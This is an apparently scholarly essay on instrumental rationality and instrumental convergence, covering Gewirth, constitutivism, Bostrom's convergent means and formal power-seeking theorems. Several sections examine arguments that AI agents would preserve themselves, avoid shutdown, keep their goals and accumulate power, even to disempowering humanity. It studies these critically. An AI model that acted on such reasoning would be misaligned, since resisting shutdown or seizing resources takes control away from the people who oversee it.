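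Kolodny argues that these requirements seem to have force because of what people believe about their own reasons. On his account, when we call someone irrational, we point out that they are failing to do what they think they have reason to do. They feel the force of their own judgement, which may be mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this explanation. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss but knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to succeed. She goes against her own judgement, yet she now seems to meet some requirement that she was breaking before.

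Other philosophers have tried to say what that requirement is. Brunero points out that incoherence guarantees a failure, since either the belief about the means is false or the intention will not succeed. Raz compares coherence to good eyesight, which is a sign that a capacity is working well. He thinks that when someone cannot give up an intention to kill, there is nothing valuable about that capacity working well on that occasion. Jonathan Way argues that an agent wastes attention and effort on an end if it doesn't intend the means. This gives the poisoner a reason either to intend the means or to give up the end, but her aunt's life gives her a far stronger reason to give up the end. Way writes in *Instrumental Rationality* that one ought not to take the means to an end if taking them would be wicked.

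The effectiveness rule gets more support from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Desire-Based Theory. Under this theory, agents ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken as a whole. This implies that a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and can do so by pressing a button, ought to press it. Under a Value-Based Theory, what people ought to do depends on which ends are worth achieving, and starting a nuclear war presumably isn't one of them.

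Kelley's account of what an agent ought to do overall has a similar difficulty. Roughly, he says the agent ought to do what it would choose after considering enough facts that no further fact would change its choice. Many torturers might stop if they properly considered what their victims feel. But the tormentor wants the pain itself, so fully understanding it may only strengthen his choice.

Someone who accepts the Desire-Based Theory can therefore treat "act so as best to achieve your goal" as a genuine "ought", but must then also accept that it applies to the madman and the tormentor. The theory also does not support weighing all times equally, because an agent that strongly prefers earlier satisfaction ought to act on that preference.

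### From equal times to equal people

Giving every time equal weight suggests a more direct argument for morality. If the difference between today and next year gives a person no reason to favour today, then perhaps the difference between people gives them no reason to favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for the view that rational agents should satisfy all the desires they will ever have, because that view rejects favouritism towards the present but allows each agent to favour itself. If the view also required impartiality between people, maximising would become a form of utilitarianism, and the tormentor would have to count his rival's pain against his own satisfaction.

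The argument depends on why the agent gives all times equal weight. If it does so because mere position never matters, it must explain why being a particular person matters. But equal weighting (β = 1) can also simply be part of what the agent wants. The tormentor wants his rival to suffer and doesn't mind when, which doesn't commit him to any principle about impartiality.

An agent can give equal weight to all times without giving equal weight to all individuals. Someone who has a tooth filled today to avoid toothache next year undergoes the discomfort and also gets the benefit. But when one person suffers for another's benefit, that benefit doesn't compensate the sufferer. Sidgwick thought an egoist could consistently appeal to the distinction between individuals to justify putting their own good first, although he rejected mere difference in time as a reason to care more about one moment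 than another.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Alan Gewirth made the most detailed attempt to derive morality from purposive action in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He did not start from the claim that rights exist. He tried to show that agents must accept certain judgements, from their own point of view, or contradict the fact that they are agents. Here is a simplified version of the argument, as any agent might put it:

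1. I act voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act for it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for this purpose, or to have a general chance of success in any other.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them, so that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
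6. What gives me this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

Gewirth defined freedom as controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice, with knowledge of the circumstances. Well-being begins with life, health and mental balance. It also includes keeping what one has, which lies, theft and broken promises can undermine, and being able to achieve more, for example through education. He concluded that agents must respect these rights in everyone their actions affect, and called this the principle of generic consistency.

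Step 6 prevents an agent from limiting the right to people like itself. Suppose the tormentor says he has the right because he is unusually clever. He must then accept that he would lose it if he became less clever. But he would still be an agent with purposes, so by step 5 he would still have to claim the right. He therefore cannot base the claim on his cleverness.

Critics have mostly attacked the move from step 4 to step 5. Gewirth argued that if I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I accept that they may take it away, which conflicts with my view that I must have it. Alasdair MacIntyre replied in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it, and that claims to rights make sense only where socially established rules exist. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), questioned whether the agent must make any rule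 for other people. An agent that makes no such rule neither forbids nor permits interference.

A runner who must win a race to qualify for the Olympics need not think that the other runners ought to let her win. She can accept that they have every reason to run as fast as they can. In the same way, the tormentor can regard his own freedom as essential and protect it with walls and guards. The first moves on Hollerith's shared list, which include securing electricity and control over one's own intelligence, are ways to meet such needs without claiming a right to anything.

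Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of published objections to Gewirth in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). One of his main replies is that the agent in step 5 claims a right by its own standards and on the basis of its own needs, without assuming that other people have any reason to respect it, so the right is not yet a moral one. Other agents' interests enter the argument only at step 7, where consistency requires the agent to take them into account. The objection that one person's needs may give nobody else a reason to act therefore does not count against step 5.

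In a 2009 article with Gerhard Bos, Beyleveld also connected the argument to the instrumental principle. The woman who plans to poison her aunt is no longer required to use cyanide if she gives up the murder. But an agent needs freedom and well-being for almost any purpose, so choosing a different one does not remove the requirement to protect them.

This explains well why agents must care about their own freedom, but it doesn't show that they must claim a right to it. If step 5 is only a demand I make by my own standards, it naturally generalises to the claim that every agent must make the same demand by its own standards. The tormentor can agree that his prisoner has as much reason to demand release as he would in her place, and still see no reason to release her. Beyleveld would reply that the tormentor already treats being an agent as enough to give him a right, so he must grant her the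 same right. That reply works only if the tormentor has claimed a right, which is the step Beyleveld's critics reject.

If Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would rule out the tormentor's goal, and an agent that wants gold would be allowed to mine it but not to enslave people to do the mining. The effectiveness rule would then only be advice about how to pursue a goal without violating anyone's rights. The argument would not favour undiscounted goals over discounted ones. An agent that discounts at 5 per cent a year also needs freedom and well-being to act, so it would have to accept the same limits.

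### Norms built into agency

Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman also start from what it is to be an agent, but their approach, a form of constitutivism, does not rely on a claim to rights. Constitutivists hold that the norms of practical reason and morality follow from the features that make someone an agent (Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*). On this view, someone who systematically ignored the norms of agency would not be acting at all, just as someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess. Constitutivists also hold that agency, unlike chess, is in some sense impossible to opt out of.

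Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as a single agent who is the author of what one does. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people get their reasons from identities such as parent, friend or citizen, and that they can value those identities only if they value themselves as beings who need reasons to act. Since she holds that reasons are shareable by nature, she concludes that people must value others as such beings too.

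Velleman thinks that agents aim to understand themselves, and so to do what makes sense to them. According to Clark, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The second step is harder, because a person can make sense to himself without being moral. The tormentor, for example, understands himself very well and would expect himself to build the prison.

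David Enoch attacked the whole approach in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that the constitutivist says all agents have. Told that it cannot act without aiming to constitute itself, the shmagent replies that it doesn't care whether its movements count as actions and is happy with "shmactions". Enoch argues that, just as the rules of chess apply only to people who have a reason to play, the norms of agency bind only those who have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from outside agency. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), he adds that constitutive norms may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

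Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other pursuit, since playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to start are all things that agents do. Second, only an agent can ask whether to be an agent. Someone who considers suicide is still weighing reasons, and if they decide to go ahead, they must still take the means. A shmagent that argued with a constitutivist would be giving and asking for reasons, so it would be an agent. A being that was not an agent might produce the same words, but they would be no more of a challenge than if a trained parrot had recited them.

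Enoch also suggests that the shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, like someone going through the motions of a game. Ferrero answers that pretending to play chess is a genuine action with its own purpose, so a person cannot avoid agency by pretending. Leffler (2019) agrees that an agent would defeat itself by becoming a shmagent, but thinks this leaves out shmagents that are already outside agency and considering whether to enter. Ferrero would say that any being able to consider this is already an agent. The disagreement is partly about whether something can weigh its options without meeting the constitutivist's definition of an agent, and the answer probably depends on how much the definition includes.

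On Ferrero's own definition, an agent need only be able to shape its conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. This makes it plausible that nobody can argue their way out of agency, but the tormentor also meets the definition, since he can explain why he chose the site for the prison and why he waited five years. Ferrero does not try to derive any particular moral norms, and he notes that some critics think the features of agency are too minimal to yield them. A richer definition, such as Korsgaard's, is more likely to rule out the tormentor, but it makes it easier for Enoch's shmagent to say that it can manage without the extra features.

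Peter Railton uses a similar idea to defend only instrumental rationality. Someone who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" seems to be asking how it would advance their ends, and so already accepts that means matter. Railton adds that this commitment cannot be just one more end, because someone who never applied instrumental reasoning to their ends would not apply it to that one either. He models his argument on a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding the premise that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts it each time but still refuses to draw the conclusion.

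If Railton's argument succeeds, every agent has some commitment to taking the means to its ends, whether those ends are kind or cruel. The argument does not require an agent to find the best plan or to give later years the same weight as earlier ones. If agency also requires a person to be unified over time, as Korsgaard thinks, that might count against the hyperbolic discounter, who plans for one reward and then takes another. It would not count against an agent with a constant discount rate of 5 per cent, whose plans stay the same. By Korsgaard's full argument, the tormentor would be wrong not to value his rival as a being who acts for reasons, whatever the tormentor's discount rate.

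## Would agents with different undiscounted goals choose the same means?

The tormentor spends five years building a hidden prison, and the agent that wants gold spends a century building power stations and spacecraft. Their goals differ, but both prepare first. The common-means rule depends on nearly all agents with undiscounted goals agreeing in this way. Where their choices differ, the rule doesn't determine what to do.

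Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would choose many of the same means. Most people who have argued about it wanted to predict what powerful artificial agents would do, but their arguments apply to any agent that chooses good means to its ends.

### Five means to almost any end

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced artificial agent would try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge, since we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though most have good reason to do it.

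Bostrom argues that having certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five and gives exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When an agent may not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can work towards its goal later | A copy could do the work as well |
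| Keeping its final goals | The agent will go on working towards them | Others will make deals with it only if its goals change |
| Better thinking and more information | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials and energy | It has no use for the technology, or discounts so heavily that development does not pay |
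| More resources | It can build more, compute more and defend itself better | Collecting them is expensive, or others already hold them |

The sea squirt is an extreme exception to the third. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

All five reasons concern what the agent can do later, so they are strongest for an agent with a long-lasting goal and no time discount. They also support general kinds of means, such as acquiring resources, rather than particular actions. An agent that wants trees needs soil and water, while one that wants to calculate the digits of pi needs computers, and they may have no use for each other's resources. Bostrom expects this difference to shrink as technology improves, because an agent with advanced technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything.

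### What an agent gains by waiting

Suppose an agent has one unit of resources, which doubles every period for ten periods. It can use the unit at once, or wait and use everything at the end. Each unit it uses yields one unit of satisfaction. Waiting multiplies the present value of its resources to the agent by (2β)¹⁰.

| β | Effect of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies the value by 1,024 | Wait |
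| 0.9 | Multiplies the value by about 357 | Wait |
| 0.45 | Multiplies the value by about 0.35 | Use at once |

The simplest argument for convergence is that the formula is the same whether the agent will turn its resources into gold, trees or prisons. The argument doesn't require β = 1, since any agent with β above 0.5 waits. Satisfaction also doesn't have to be proportional to resources. If it is their square root, waiting still multiplies satisfaction by 32 at β = 1 and by about 11 at β = 0.9.

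Resources cannot keep doubling in ordinary space. An agent that expands in every direction at a fixed speed controls a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Suppose the agent's resources grow in the same way and it must use them all in a single period t. Their value today is then t³ × β^t.

| β | Best period to stop | Resources by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | About 22,000 units |
| 0.99 | 298 | About 26 million units |
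| 0.999 | 2,998 | About 27 billion units |
| 1 | Never | No limit |

The agent stops when one more period of growth no longer makes up for the discount. Its resources grow by about 11 per cent between periods 28 and 29, but by only about 1 per cent between periods 298 and 299. The growth rate falls towards zero, so even a tiny discount eventually outweighs it. With no discount (β = 1), the agent always gains by waiting, and if growth never ends it has no best plan, like the owner of the wine that improves for ever.

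Bostrom expects growth to end because the universe's accelerating expansion will put distant regions out of reach. An undiscounted agent would then have a last period to wait for. He also expects growth to be uneven. While the agent fills the Milky Way, which is roughly a disc, its resources would grow more like the square of time. If they grew that way throughout, an agent with β = 0.99 would stop waiting at about period 199.

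An agent that discounts may keep expanding if, unlike the agent in the example, it can grow and use what it has at the same time. Bostrom points out that discounting then reduces the present cost of a future expedition as well as its present benefit. Suppose a space probe costs 1 unit and brings back 5 units a hundred periods later. At β = 0.99, the return is worth about 1.83 units at launch, whether the launch is in period 10 or period 10,000, so the agent keeps launching probes. At β = 0.98, the return is worth only 0.66 units, so the agent never launches one.

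### What the theorems prove

In both growth examples, the agent's only use for its resources is to pursue its goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask what an agent would do with parts of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, give each region a utility that depends on its final state, and add these utilities up. An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's utility is the same whatever its final state.

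Their term for a plan that repays whatever resources it uses in a region, and produces some new ones, is a "cheap lunch". Solar panels are an example, because they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about a region with a cheap lunch:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region and can fit the cheap lunch into one of its best plans, then at least one best plan draws new resources from the region.
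- If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan draws new resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that it cares less than it stands to gain elsewhere.

The proofs are short because extra resources never take away an option. If an agent can improve its result by collecting them, without any lasting loss, a plan that leaves them alone is not its best.

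For example, suppose an agent can make 100 statues without touching a meadow, or 130 if it uses the meadow's timber. If the difference between the best and worst state of the meadow is worth 20 statues to the agent, every best plan takes something from the meadow. If the difference is worth 40 statues, the theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but may care more about some regions than others. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about a region, it still changes the region, setting some of the bits there to 1 and burning nearly all the rest.

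The model cannot show what difference discounting makes, because utility depends only on the final state and delay does not reduce it. Such a utility function fits Hollerith's concern with how reality "ends up" better than it fits an undiscounted goal. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, the model can represent self-preservation only crudely.

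In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent that moves step by step among a finite number of states and gets a fixed reward each time it visits one. The agent's goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. To find out what most goals favour, they take a list and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way.

One theorem compares two moves that lead to separate parts of the model. If the first part contains a region with the same layout as the second, then at least as many reassigned goals favour the first move as the second, whatever the discount factor. Another result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which is one way to give all times equal weight. Most such goals favour moving towards a larger set of states in which the agent could remain. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by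 Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the best policies "tend to" take an action if it is best for most reward functions, so some agents may not take it.

A fork in a road illustrates the second result. The left path leads to a single place where the agent must stay for ever. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to any one of three places and stay there for ever. Each of the five places, including the junction, has an independent random reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

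An agent that cares only about the next step compares the place on the left with the junction, and goes right half the time. An agent with almost no discount hardly cares about one step at the junction, so it compares the place on the left with the best of the three on the right. Each of these four places is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right three quarters of the time.

For discount factors in between, write L for the reward on the left, J for the reward at the junction and M for the highest of the three rewards beyond it. The agent goes right if

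(1 − β)J + βM > L.

On average J is 1/2 and M is 3/4, and L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of going right is therefore (1 − β)/2 + 3β/4, or 1/2 + β/4. It is 62.5 per cent at β = 0.5 and 72.5 per cent at β = 0.9. Giving more weight to later times makes agents with different goals more likely to agree, but the change is gradual.

After the junction, the agents that go right divide equally among the three places there, so a quarter of all the agents end up at each of the four final places. The quarter that go left would do worse if they copied the majority. An agent that knows its goal and its options has no reason to follow the common-means rule at this junction, although the rule might help an agent that had to choose before it knew its goal.

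Agents agree more when they have more destinations to choose from. With 99 places beyond the junction instead of three, 99 per cent of nearly undiscounted agents would go right. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a more general result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small example where one of four permanent states represents shutdown, at least three quarters of the reassigned goals favour avoiding it. They add that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

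### Which goals count as "most"?

These percentages depend on what counts as a separate state in the model. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later version of *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move around Dreamland and count sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

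We can make the same change at the fork by replacing the single place on the left with nine rooms for counting sheep, each with its own random reward. Only three of the twelve final places are then on the right, so a nearly undiscounted agent goes right only a quarter of the time.

Thorstad thinks either response to Dreamland is a problem for Turner and colleagues. If most agents would go there, anyone worried about agents resisting shutdown can offer them Dreamland. If sensible agents would see that the rooms for counting sheep are much alike, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what agents will choose.

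A defender could reply that some states differ in ways that matter to many goals. If the three places on the right are a farm, a mine and a library, agents with different goals have good reason to care which one they reach. The reply is fair, but it relies on a judgement about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow samples goals differently. He assigns a random degree of satisfaction to each complete way the world might be, including what the agent chooses. Every world has the same expected satisfaction, high and low values are equally likely, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. An agent with desires sampled this way is equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a one-off decision, even if one would bring it a fortune and the other would leave it with nothing.

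Gallow does find three weaker kinds of convergence. The first is a bias towards options that leave less to chance, which he proves for desires drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose one option leads to a single outcome for sure, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, which tends to be middling, so it is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. The sure option is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each coin toss about 32 per cent.

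The second is a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. It may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with its new ones. Each is equally likely to be the one it likes best. The agent gets two of the three by keeping its desires, so it keeps them two thirds of the time.

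The third is a bias towards having more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one-in-ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent usually waits.

The bias towards choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game by taking a safe option, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices than stopping, so the bias makes the agent more likely to play. If it played ten times, it would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

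This result depends on allowing the agent to care about anything at all, including whether it plays roulette. A lighthouse keeper whose goal is to maximise the total number of lit nights, by contrast, would choose not to play, because playing adds no lit nights and death would prevent the keeper from lighting the lamp again. A keeper who wanted dark nights instead might not mind dying, but could get the same result by leaving the lamp unlit, and so would have no reason to prefer roulette either.

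Convergence is therefore easier to defend for goals measured by scoring the state of the world each year and adding up the scores. But these are a small fraction of the goals in Gallow's sample, and they do not include every goal that treats all times alike. For example, the keeper who wants the lamp never to go out cares about the whole history. In comments on a draft, Gallow said that critics should object to his way of distributing probability over desires, and that he would want to hear what they would use instead.

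Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume less than Turner or Benson-Tilsen. He doesn't require rewards at each step or a world divided into regions. He considers a finite set of outcomes and allows any probability distribution over their utilities, as long as swapping the utilities of different outcomes leaves an assignment equally likely and no range of assignments has zero probability. He concludes that agents converge on power in several senses, but that some pairs of options cannot be ranked by power.

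Suppose an agent can have either a ship or a laboratory. The ship is better for some goals and the laboratory for others, so without knowing the goal there may be no answer to which gives more power. Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In his model, the power to bring about any outcome serves every goal at least as well as any other option does. But if an agent objects to having such power, every outcome it reaches by using that power includes something it objects to.

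| Work | What the agent cares about | How time enters | What agents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The final state of each region | Only the end counts | Using regions they care little about |
| Turner and colleagues | Each state it visits | Discounted total or long-run average | Keeping options open, for most goals |
| Gallow | Complete worlds, including its own choices | Any pattern over time | Less chance, more choices, and often keeping their desires |
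| Tarsney | Final outcomes | No fixed rule for weighing times | Power, where options can be ranked by it |

Thorstad also objects to treating real goals as if they were drawn at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two outcomes produces a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, far more of the possible rearrangements of his values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The theorems therefore do not predict how agents will behave without some information about how they get their goals.

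This objection is strong against a forecast but weaker against the kind of ethic Roko proposed, which depends on what possible agents would want rather than what actual agents are like. Still, as these models show, different ways of sampling possible agents' goals can lead to different lists of common means.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom's thesis relies on inferring what agents will probably pursue from what would be useful to them. Gallow and Thorstad both reject this inference. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

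The growth examples leave out these downsides. Some of them matter less when the goal is undiscounted, since ten years of work is small next to a thousand years of benefits. But an undiscounted goal does not make up for equally lasting damage to something else the agent values. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For an agent that maximises, the relevant test is whether a means raises expected total goal satisfaction after all its downsides are counted, not just whether it would be useful to have.

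Agents may also differ in how much of a means they seek. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, and argues that Turner and colleagues do not show that agents would pursue that much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An ethic that requires everyone to acquire resources would also need a stopping point, and agents with different goals would choose different ones.

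Of the means on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible, but it is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not tend to preserve their goals, because once an agent has abandoned a goal, it no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This fits the weak instrumental principle, which an agent can satisfy by giving up the goal.

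The effectiveness rule demands more, because before an agent abandons its goal, it can still use that goal to compare the results of keeping it and dropping it. Judged by its current goal, an agent that wants gold does worse if it stops wanting it, so the timing argument doesn't show that a maximising agent would be indifferent to the change.

Such an agent can still have reason to change its goals in special cases. Gallow imagines one that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes the agent want to push the right one instead, and pushing the right button makes it want to push the left one again. The agent can keep its original goal only by never pushing the left button. Bostrom gives a more familiar case, in which a couple who do not particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

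### Goals that end early, fill up or forbid the means

Even among agents that weigh all times equally, some have little use for the means on Bostrom's list. One reason is that their goals may not last long enough. If the agent that wants gold has T years in all, spending a century to multiply its yearly yield by ten is better than mining at once only if

10 × (T − 100) > T,

which requires a little over 111 years. An agent with 110 years should mine at once, even with no time discount. Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible is more extreme. Any time it spent on improving its mind or gathering resources would only delay the milk.

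Other goals last but can be fully satisfied. A keeper who already has enough oil to light one lamp every night gets no further satisfaction from turning ten barrels into 10,240. If collecting the extra oil meant leaving the lamp dark for a night, the keeper would refuse. The doubling example works only for an agent that can turn more resources into more satisfaction.

Bostrom warns that an agent with a modest goal may not behave modestly. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted or that one is faulty. An inspection that cuts this chance to 0.1 per cent, by finding and correcting most errors, is worth 0.009 of the value of success. A second inspection that cuts it to 0.01 per cent is worth another 0.0009. If inspections have no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and may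 keep acquiring resources to check with. If each inspection has a downside equal to 0.001 of the value of success, the agent stops after the first. A limited goal is therefore not enough to limit the agent's behaviour, but it may be enough when combined with even a small penalty for further action.

Some goals rule out a common means. An agent that wants only to die has no reason to preserve itself once it has the chance to end its life. An agent that wants to remain ignorant of something has a reason not to learn about it, and one that wants a valley left untouched for ever has a reason not to mine there. All three agents may care as much about the distant future as about today. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third result does not cover them if they would lose at least as much by using the means as they would gain elsewhere.

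When an agent merely dislikes a means, removing the time discount can make it more or less willing to use that means. Suppose the agent whose resources double for ten periods has to clear a forest first, and that doing so reduces its satisfaction by 100 units once, at the start. Its 1 unit would then grow to 1,024. An agent with β = 0.7 refuses, because the present value of those 1,024 units is only about 29. An agent with β = 1 values them at the full 1,024, so it clears the forest.

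Suppose instead that the agent loses 2 units of satisfaction in every period without the forest, for a thousand periods. At β = 0.9, these losses add up to only about 20 units in present value, so the agent clears the forest to turn 1 unit into 357. At β = 1, they add up to 2,000 units, which is more than it could gain, so it leaves the forest standing. Another undiscounted agent that did not care about forests would clear it.

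## Does the agreement last when the agents share a world?

Most of the examples of shared means so far involve an agent alone in its world. Carl objected that an agent that wants suffering and one that wants pleasure would each seek power for its own side. Roko replied that he meant each agent in isolation, which leaves open what happens when they meet.

Another reader copied this exchange into a comment under Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, giving only Carl's first name. This Carl may have been Carl Shulman, who was writing about the same questions, but this is unconfirmed. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a 2010 paper by Shulman on Omohundro's drives and another, with Joshua Fox, called *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*.

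Suppose two agents share ten units of resources, and each turns every unit it holds into one unit of what it wants. One agent wants suffering, and its score is total suffering minus total pleasure. The other wants pleasure, and its score is total pleasure minus total suffering. In a second pair, used for comparison, one agent wants gold, the other wants trees, and neither cares what the other makes.

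| Who holds the resources | Scores of suffering agent / pleasure agent | Scores of gold agent / tree agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering or gold agent holds all 10 | 10 / −10 | 10 / 0 |
| Pleasure or tree agent holds all 10 | −10 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Each holds 5 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Suffering or gold agent holds 2, the other holds 8 | −6 / 6 | 2 / 8 |
| Nobody, because the resources are destroyed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

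All four agents accept the sentence "I should hold the resources", but each uses "I" to refer to itself, so they disagree about who should hold them.

The table also shows why such agents may prefer everyone to have less power, as Carl suggested. A suffering agent with two of the ten units would rather destroy everything, because that raises its score from −6 to 0. A gold agent in the same position would lose its two units by doing so. The gold and tree agents may also be able to trade, for example by swapping soil for ore, but the suffering and pleasure agents cannot both gain from trading, since whatever one gains the other loses.

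### Is destroying rivals a shared means?

Another commenter under Yudkowsky's reply suggested that destroying all agents with different goals would be useful for almost any goal, and that Roko had probably not considered this when he proposed treating such means as ends. Tyler answered that destroying everyone else looks useful only to someone who ignores how many resources it takes. He said that animals normally have more productive things to do than wage war on their own species.

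Whether the losses from war are too great to justify an attack depends partly on how much the attacker discounts future satisfaction. Suppose two agents share a territory that yields 10 units of satisfaction a year for 1,000 years, and each takes 5. Either can start a war in which each side immediately loses 40 units and the winner takes the whole territory. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, an attacker that does not discount expects 10,000p − 40 from war and 5,000 from peace, so it attacks if p is above 0.504. With a yearly discount factor of β = 0.9, war is worth about 100p − 40 and peace about 50, so the agent attacks only if p is above about 0.9.

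Tyler's reply therefore works for evenly matched agents, but an undiscounted agent needs only a slight advantage to prefer war, because it suffers the war's losses once and then holds the territory for centuries. Members of the same species often have similar strength, which may be why his examples are peaceful. But people have driven many other species to extinction, often by taking their land rather than fighting them.

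A bargain could still prevent the war. If p is 0.6, the attacker expects 5,960 units from fighting and the defender expects 3,960. Splitting the yearly yield so that the attacker gets 6 units and the defender gets 4 would give them totals of 6,000 and 4,000, which is better for both. But the stronger side gets more, and each must trust the other to keep the bargain. If the defender is growing stronger, the attacker may doubt that the defender will still accept 4 units a year in a century, and so may attack while it has the advantage.

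The reply also fails when the goals themselves conflict. The pleasure agent would benefit from stopping the suffering agent even if it gained no territory.

### When cooperation pays

Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote his conclusion that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". J. Storrs Hall similarly expected powerful machines to behave ethically in order to gain from trade. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he predicts that machines will evolve "unselfish genes" and become wiser than people.

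*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that the AI safety researcher known as Davidad now thinks current models have grasped a natural concept of the Good and would become better by improving themselves. Even if this is true of those models, it does not show that an agent that wants only gold has reason to be good.

The usual test of Waser's kind of argument is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the gold agent and the tree agent can each respect the boundary between their territories or raid the other side. If both respect it, each gets 3 units. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by raiding, whatever the other does, so two agents that follow the effectiveness rule both raid and get 1 each instead of 3.

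In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. He did not think this refuted the theory that each person should pursue their own interests, because that theory is about individual rationality and need not serve as a collective code. But he thought it was a serious fault in a morality, which has to be a code for everyone. The effectiveness rule can therefore survive this objection as advice to one agent, but the objection is serious if the rule is meant as a common ethic. The problem would disappear if both agents had the same impartial goal, such as maximising the total of gold and trees, since neither would then want to raid.

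David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested agents can escape the dilemma. His constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it expects will cooperate, even when it would gain more by cheating, while a straightforward maximiser cheats whenever it would gain by doing so. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser if agents can recognise one another's dispositions well enough.

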